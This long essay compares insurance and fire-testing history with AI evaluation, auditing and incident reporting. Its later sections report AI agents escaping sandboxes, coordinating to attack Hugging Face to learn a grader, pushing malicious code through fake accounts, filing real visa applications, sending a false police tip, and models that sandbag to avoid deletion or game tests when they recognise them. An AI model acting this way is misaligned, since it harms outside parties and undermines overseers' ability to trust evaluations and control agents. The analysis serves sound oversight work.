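Before September 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. They kept doing so after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even though assessing risk was their profession. After the attacks of 11 September, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Airlines and builders could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements,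 and construction projects stopped until the federal government stepped in.

Insurance worked better for nuclear power. At first, insurers would not cover nuclear plants, and electricity companies would not build them without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above a limit. The insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adds surcharges for the problems they find.

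A 1981 study calculated that the premiums insurers charged for nuclear reactors implied one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. A government study published in 1975 had estimated one for every 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. They could not have got their figure from claims alone. Actuaries commonly require 1,082 claims before they rely fully on claims data, and at one accident per 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 400 reactors would need more than a thousand years to produce that many.

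This is the best evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe without many catastrophes to learn from. But insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain, which would have made the premiums imply more accidents than the insurers expected. The premiums may therefore have proved accurate partly because the insurers were cautious. The insurers also risked a limited amount of money. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay about the first $500 million per accident, then the nuclear industry collectively pays up to about $13 billion, and then the government pays. After inflation, the insurers' pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

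Trout concludes from such cases that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know it exists, and badly when it takes them by surprise. In another of his examples, COVID-19, life insurers had planned for a pandemic and managed fairly well, whereas business-interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. People at least already discuss the danger of AI catastrophes. But nuclear engineers also had models of how a plant could fail, which AI developers still lack, and reactors changed little for decades.

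### The proposed mandate

Left to themselves, insurers will probably not offer much cover for AI catastrophes. From conversations in the industry, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and to sell almost none much above $500 million. He therefore proposes a law with four main requirements:

- Only the few developers of frontier AI would have to buy the insurance.
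- It would cover named catastrophic risks, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more, and could not exclude harms such as attacks with biological weapons or the collapse of critical infrastructure.
- Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.
- The insurer would need a strong financial rating.

Trout hopes the developers would respond by forming a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they did not, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool, which would charge more. He argues that an insurer with $2 billion at stake and only a few customers would have to study the technology closely. The ban on pure captives matters because a developer that insures itself would have no outsider checking its work.

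A broader law could do much less. Trout expects that if it covered thousands of businesses for $100 million each, insurers would compete on price, wait for claims and spend little on understanding any one customer.

The proposal is plausible for large accidents that society survives, but it leaves out human extinction. An insurer sets its premium by what it expects to pay, and it would pay nothing after extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk, however likely it is. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering smaller disasters with related causes may help to control the risk. As with precursors, this works only if the causes really are shared.

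### The reply from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would find out which precautions worked, reward companies for adopting them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. The market grew but did little to improve security, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*.

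One reason they give is that many attacks went unreported and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Another is that insurers relied on questionnaires instead of thorough technical inspections. A company might truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even though some of its old accounts lacked it. Because insurers could not judge a customer's security, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security paid much the same as a similar company that did not.

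Insurers may also have made it harder to learn from incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers may avoid collecting detailed records because people suing their customers could obtain them. Fire insurance, by contrast, began with pooled records.

Cyber insurers have nevertheless done well financially. In 2017 two huge attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as evidence that they price the risk well overall. This is consistent with what Schwarcz and Wolff say, because an insurer can make money by charging the right average price, but its prices give customers a reason to take precautions only if those precautions lower what they pay.

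Some people think better of cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout and colleagues note that the insurers with the lowest claims did much better than those with the highest during the 2020 ransomware surge, when criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment. They think better inspection and advice explain part of this, but some insurers will always come out ahead in a ranking by results, partly by luck. The report also cites a survey of German businesses in which losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and 250% across the economy. Insurers prefer careful customers, so this difference would probably exist even if they had changed nobody's behaviour.

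Many AI failures are accidents, which makes them more like fires than like cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff grant this, but they doubt it will help insurers much while the technology changes so quickly, and they think the safety of an AI system is even harder to assess than the security of a computer network. A fire inspector could see whether a building had sprinklers, but according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the precautions they claim to take exist.

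Trout concedes much of this, but argues that insurers can make specific precautions a condition of cover even if they can't price them accurately. He adds that a crude premium based on a company's size would still discourage the company from deploying AI too widely. This seems right, but the benefits would be smaller than those the factory mutuals provided.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report harms and test their systems. California has moved some way in this direction. A state law signed in September 2025 requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made some of them liable for harm.

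### AI insurance in 2026

Most insurance for AI is unintended. Policies written for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability often cover harm from AI because they do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers have not priced this exposure and often do not know how large it is.

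Insurers have begun to remove AI from their liability coverage. In January 2026, standard clauses took effect that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. One reason for the exclusions is the rise in lawsuits. American consumers filed about 800 over AI in 2025, 140% more than the year before.

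A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI, including losses from invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement. These policies have limits of up to $50 million, but they are expensive and often narrow. A blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, by an AIUC employee, names four start-ups in this market: AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that the market will grow as cyber insurance did, and that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may be right about growth, but cyber insurance grew without making its customers much safer.

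AIUC is trying to avoid that outcome with AIUC-1, a standard it revises every quarter. To be certified, a company must describe its precautions and also pass technical tests of its AI agents. This resembles fire insurers' support for Underwriters Laboratories, and it addresses the complaint about questionnaires better than most alternatives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares the standard favourably with three others in some respects, but three of the report's authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. The report discloses this and lists some of the standard's disadvantages.

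AIUC-1 applies to businesses that build or use AI agents, and has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses that begin with a failure in one of those models, because such a failure could hit thousands of customers at once. This is prudent for the insurers, but it means that premiums in this market give frontier developers very little reason to make their models safer.

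## What testing laboratories proved about fire, and what AI tests can prove

An insurer that offers a discount for a fire door needs to know whether the door will hold back a fire. Claims records could not show this for a new product, and in the 1890s manufacturers were selling many new products, especially electrical ones. In 1893 William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair for the city's fire insurers. He had already suggested a testing laboratory to Boston's insurers, who declined to set one up. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill ran his first test in Chicago on 24 March 1894, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. He worked in a room above a fire patrol station. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

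Insurers wanted a single laboratory partly because their experts kept disagreeing. In the 1890s people began to light buildings with acetylene, which they made from calcium carbide and water in crude generators that tended to explode. Engineers in different cities published conflicting reports on the generators, so the National Board of Fire Underwriters moved all the testing to Chicago. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) tells this story. The book flatters UL, which owned the copyright, but it describes the laboratory's methods in detail.

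### How a product won the label

A manufacturer who wanted UL's label sent in samples, and engineers tested them against a written standard for that kind of product. The engineers often tried to break the samples. They operated one batch of electrical switches six thousand times, and they tested under conditions that the products would rarely meet. A council of specialists then reviewed the results.

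The samples that passed never went on sale, so UL also had to check that the factory was making the same product. It wrote a handbook of checks for each product, and its inspectors visited regularly, sometimes unannounced. A manufacturer could not change the product, even to improve it, without consulting UL first. One company with twelve plants in the scheme thought the visits were unnecessary because its own rules were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some plants ignored those rules and that none of the company's own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. The company took three years to fix all the problems.

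The label was valuable because buyers looked for it. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, a dealer paid $10 a hundred for electrical receptacles that the auctioneer had wrongly described as approved. When the dealer found out, the auctioneer had to auction them again, and the best bid was $4. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to want a favourable result, and UL billed them for at least some of its inspections. One manufacturer was so pleased when his device passed that he gave each of four engineers a thousand-dollar watch. UL's president made him take the watches back. Insurers had founded UL to protect their own money, and would have to pay for fires if the label went to bad products.

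### A wall in the furnace

In April 1922 American cities badly needed cheap houses, but their building codes forbade the usual cheap construction because it spread fire. UL's engineers wanted to know whether an inexpensive wall could be safe enough. They nailed metal lath to both sides of a wooden frame, covered the lath with gypsum plaster, and mounted the partition in the front of a large gas furnace with one side exposed to the flames.

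In a standard fire test, engineers raise the temperature along a fixed curve, so that walls tested in different furnaces face much the same fire. UL Research Institutes trace the curve to a study of building columns published in 1919, and laboratories still use it. The international version of the curve, which is very similar, is

T = 20 + 345 × log₁₀(8t + 1),

where T is the furnace temperature in degrees Celsius and t is the time in minutes. The furnace reaches about 576°C after five minutes, 842°C after half an hour and 945°C after an hour.

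After an hour, the engineers rolled the partition out of the furnace and turned a fire hose on it while it was still glowing. They did this because some walls survive a fire but crumble when firefighters spray them with cold water. The water tore off the plaster, but the fire had damaged less than a tenth of the wooden frame. The engineers concluded that such a wall would be an effective barrier for an hour. In similar tests of windows, they hung strips of cloth at various distances from the glass to see whether heat passing through it could start a second fire.

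Many products failed at first. When UL began to test "fire windows" in 1903, none passed, and manufacturers treated the tests as a joke. UL never relaxed the requirements, and twenty years later nearly a hundred manufacturers were making windows that met them.

Furnace tests also revealed problems that nobody had predicted, which let engineers go through most of the accident-learning loop without an accident. Builders expected certain heavy wooden columns to carry their load for an hour in a fire, but the columns failed after about thirty minutes, always at the ends. Engineers stopped several tests partway through, cut the columns up and found that moderate heat had made the wood at the ends soft, almost like plastic. They designed insulated caps for the ends, and the columns then lasted an hour and a half on average.

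### Why the results carried over to real fires

Brearley wrote that fire is "subject to natural laws" at every stage. Engineers know which conditions affect a wall in a fire, and they can reproduce all of them: how hot the fire gets, how long it lasts, how much weight the wall carries, and whether cold water hits it. A real fire will not follow the standard curve exactly, so a wall rated for one hour might last forty minutes in a very fierce fire or two hours in a mild one. But a wall that survives an hour at 945°C should also survive an hour at 800°C, so engineers don't have to test every temperature in between.

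Factory inspections gave buyers reason to believe that the wall they bought resembled the one tested in the furnace. Plaster also behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a building, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested.

The furnace could not reproduce everything that might happen to a product in use. UL told a manufacturer of rolling doors for barns and warehouses that his door was not "sparrow proof", which he took as a joke. Within six months, customers complained that sparrows had nested in an opening in the door and the nests stopped it from closing.

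### How manufacturers defeated the tests before Grenfell

The Grenfell Tower fire shows that a good test is of little use if the product's seller can control the sample or the report. The public inquiry blamed much of what went wrong on "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding panels and insulation.

Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. In 2014, after failing an earlier test, it tested a mock-up wall containing its insulation at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a private laboratory that the government once owned. The wall passed because it also contained fire-resistant boards in critical positions. The test report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found that BRE staff were complicit. Celotex then sold the insulation as suitable for tall buildings.

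Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the wall, used a 2005 test to market the product for years. It continued to do so after changing the product in 2006, and even after tests of walls with the new version went disastrously. The 2005 result would not have justified the marketing even if the product had stayed the same, because the test applied only to the particular combination of materials in the mock-up.

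Arconic supplied the cladding panels. Builders could rivet them flat to the wall or, as at Grenfell, fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes. By 2005, Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. The inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the extent of the danger and did not give the results to the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products. Arconic has denied misleading anyone.

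The physics of fire caused none of these failures. In 2001, BRE tested panels with the same kind of plastic core for the government. The panels burned violently, but the government did not publish this correct result. UL's factory inspections were designed to catch a change like Kingspan's. The British Board of Agrément also had checks but failed to apply them properly, and the inquiry thought the Board had not managed the conflict between keeping its customers and judging their products rigorously. The Board had less to lose from a bad certificate than the insurers behind UL had from a bad label.

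### What a test of an AI model measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a frontier AI model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. An alignment evaluation examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend when it has an opportunity not to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses for alignment evaluations. A third-party audit checks the developer's safeguards and conduct as well as its models.

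Capability evaluations are the AI tests most like furnace tests. If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it can probably break into similar real ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time, or it might have failed on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

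Scores can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. AISI has also caught models trying to cheat in capability tests. It regards its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

A deeper problem for alignment evaluations is that nobody knows which features of a situation determine whether a model will deceive its users, so there is no equivalent of the temperature curve for deception. An engineer who tests a wall at one temperature can draw conclusions about a lower one, but a model that behaves well in two test situations may still behave badly in a third that looks to us like a mixture of both. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) accepts that pre-release tests can find some kinds of failure,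 but argues that they cannot fully predict what a system will do in complex social and technical settings.

In one respect AI is easier to test than doors, since every copy of a model is identical and there are no bad batches. But the model is only part of the product. Customers connect it to their tools and data, and give it permission to act. Developers also use models internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which was too late to catch some recent incidents that happened much earlier in development. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from more access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

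### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is or may be testing it. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, and they correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed to distinguish tests from real use, but this does not show that the model used it.

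More recent models often recognise tests but seldom say so. IAPS cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so researchers who relied on reading what the model wrote would have missed most of this awareness. Evaluation awareness in Chinese models also rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

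The highest figure so far is from December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure does not measure how accurately the model identifies tests, because a model that suspected a test in everything it did, including real work, would also get a very high score. Such suspicion could even be harmless if the model always behaved as though somebody might be testing it.

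A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic had investigators examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. The complaint is fair, because this is what readers of the safety results most need to know.

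An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the main comparison used a single artificial environment.

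*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation had the largest gaps.

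These results are more reassuring about the six models than about the tests. A laboratory could correct for a furnace that always ran too hot. It is much harder to correct for an error that depends on what each model infers about the test's purpose, particularly if the next model infers something different. Researchers can also measure the gap only for situations that arise in real use, and the most dangerous ones should almost never arise.

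A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness could weaken a good result. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and we have a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If a dangerous model recognised the test 80% of the time and behaved well whenever it did, the test would catch only 18% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 17%. This is a pessimistic case, because real models do not seem to behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test, and evaluators can run many different tests. But running more tests will not help much if the model recognises all of them for the same reason.

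Bad results in AI tests are more reliable evidence than good ones. After a model attacked real people's software during one of AISI's own tests, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks that nothing is real. A model that believes this for poor reasons could make the same mistake outside a test.

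That incident also shows that testing AI can itself be dangerous. AISI had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions are sensible, but a more tightly controlled test may also be less like real use and easier for a model to recognise. Merrill's successors could heat a furnace to the temperature of a burning city without this trade-off.

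### Who could certify frontier AI

Government institutes are the most independent testers of AI, since taxpayers fund them. AISI tests leading models before and after release, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* reports that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. But AISI does not award a label that buyers can look for, and it does not want to impose requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it hopes to work with the industry on good practice that could later inform formal standards. UL's standards were not laws either, but insurers gave manufacturers a financial reason to meet them.

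*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for private auditors. It defines an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to confidential information, and it proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, which nobody managed to do with Celotex. Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

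AI companies currently have a great deal of control over outside assessments of their systems. Most of these assessments use public information and products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or might do so, including UL Solutions, which descends from Merrill's laboratory.

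AIUC-1, the insurers' standard for AI agents, is the closest in form to UL's label. As with most business certificates, the company that wants one pays for it. The certificate gives a buyer some assurance about a customer-service agent, for example, but very little about whether the frontier model inside it is dangerous.

Another proposal, similar to UL's factory inspections, comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they argue that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly committed to the idea, though such commitments are easier to abandon than legal duties. Illinois's SB 315 does legally require large frontier developers to hire an independent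 auditor every year to check their compliance with the law, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use independent evaluators.

An annual audit may be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) similarly objects that even a flawless test before release covers only a single moment, and that there are few ways to observe systems afterwards. UL dealt with this problem by forbidding manufacturers to change a labelled product without asking. Frontier developers would probably not accept such a rule for every update, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Such a certificate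 would be accurate, but a buyer would have to keep checking whether it was still valid.

Certificates may work better for the parts of a company that change more slowly, such as its management, its security and the way it monitors its own AI agents. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was much more like testing a fire door, because the evaluator could attack a safeguard directly and see whether it held. But AI models, unlike fires, may get better at getting past the same safeguard with each new version.

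## What recent AI failures taught, and who had to report them

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took unauthorised actions against people who had nothing to do with the tests the agents were working on. These failures were survivable, because nobody died and the organisations responsible could study what had gone wrong and try again. They were also fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results. People can therefore learn from AI accidents, but how much they learned in 2026 depended on who noticed each failure, who investigated it and whether anyone had to report it.

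### The breach of Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. It did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. The agents got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road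 ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read that a grader would check how they found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

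OpenAI could have stopped this much earlier. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, but the leaders who handled that failure did not know about the message board. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

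The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and OpenAI linked it to the attack the next day. The first repair had failed because many agents still had impossible tasks and kept looking for another way to pass.

OpenAI learned some useful lessons without fully understanding why the model behaved as it did, much as New York learned from a locked door. During these tests, OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards that protect its customers, and it was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning as they work. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be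 too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

The deeper cause is less certain. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their test environments, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which models of this capability use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also paused part of its training in August and began teaching models to stop and report a broken task.

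At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company checked its safeguards in smaller runs. Some other research was slowly resuming under the new controls, and some was waiting for further upgrades. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had let tests resume two days after opening a security investigation. The company is also clarifying its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

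### The British government's test

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people and used their accounts to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour and found no resulting harm, but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

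AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These rates come from a single challenge under unusual conditions, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

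The test was partly to blame. In some runs, AISI had set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Rasmussen had warned that regulators faced a similar problem, with technology changing too fast for them to keep up.

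AISI could not tell whether the model had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. This makes it harder to explain the attack as a simple misunderstanding.

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day in October as AISI's follow-up. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models more often recognised the test. The disagreement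 matters because, if the second explanation is right, the problem may be less solved than it looks.

AISI is now adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. When it published its report in August, it was also arranging an independent review by METR.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three earlier cyber tests. Anthropic had found these incidents by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a group of transcripts. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It might have remained undiscovered if Anthropic had not been preparing those records for METR.

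In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had asked the model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that officials processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

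Another model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a law requiring companies to report incidents within a fixed number of days of discovering them would have done little to shorten it.

Anthropic has since revised how it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The public knows what happened mostly from the company's own account. The harm was slight, but the visa applications showed a general risk that an agent unable to finish a task in a practice environment will finish it in the real world.

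### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Much the same thing happened in October at Trajectory Labs, a small firm that evaluates AI. The firm gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They tried to exploit the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but the agents twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

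Both organisations published reports on 13 November, although nobody required them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should get informed consent before a test that might affect others, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards.

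Neely thinks each organisation was candid largely because it knew the other would publish. He compares such reports to the records insurers built up before governments regulated shipping and electrical goods. He concedes that two reports are little evidence for this and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

Other cases from 2026 are less encouraging. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives both examples. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

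### How the inquiries compare with an air-accident investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, is separate from the airlines and their regulator. It decides which questions to ask, can compel people to hand over evidence, and publishes conclusions that airlines can't edit. No inquiry into the AI incidents of 2026 had all of these advantages.

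METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest with their inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used AI to help them read about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An NTSB investigation often takes a year or more, but the investigators finished in weeks, which is valuable when developers may replace the model within months.

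OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded incidents in training before 26 June, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its proposed remedies. The investigators therefore could not examine why OpenAI had missed its early warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's own report for that part of the story. At Grenfell, some of the inquiry's most important findings came from asking who had known of the danger and failed to act.

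OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have needed to worry about future invitations.

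A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that such methods "would fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their first visit left gaps. Both are right, because OpenAI was unusually cooperative and a company with more to hide could have refused.

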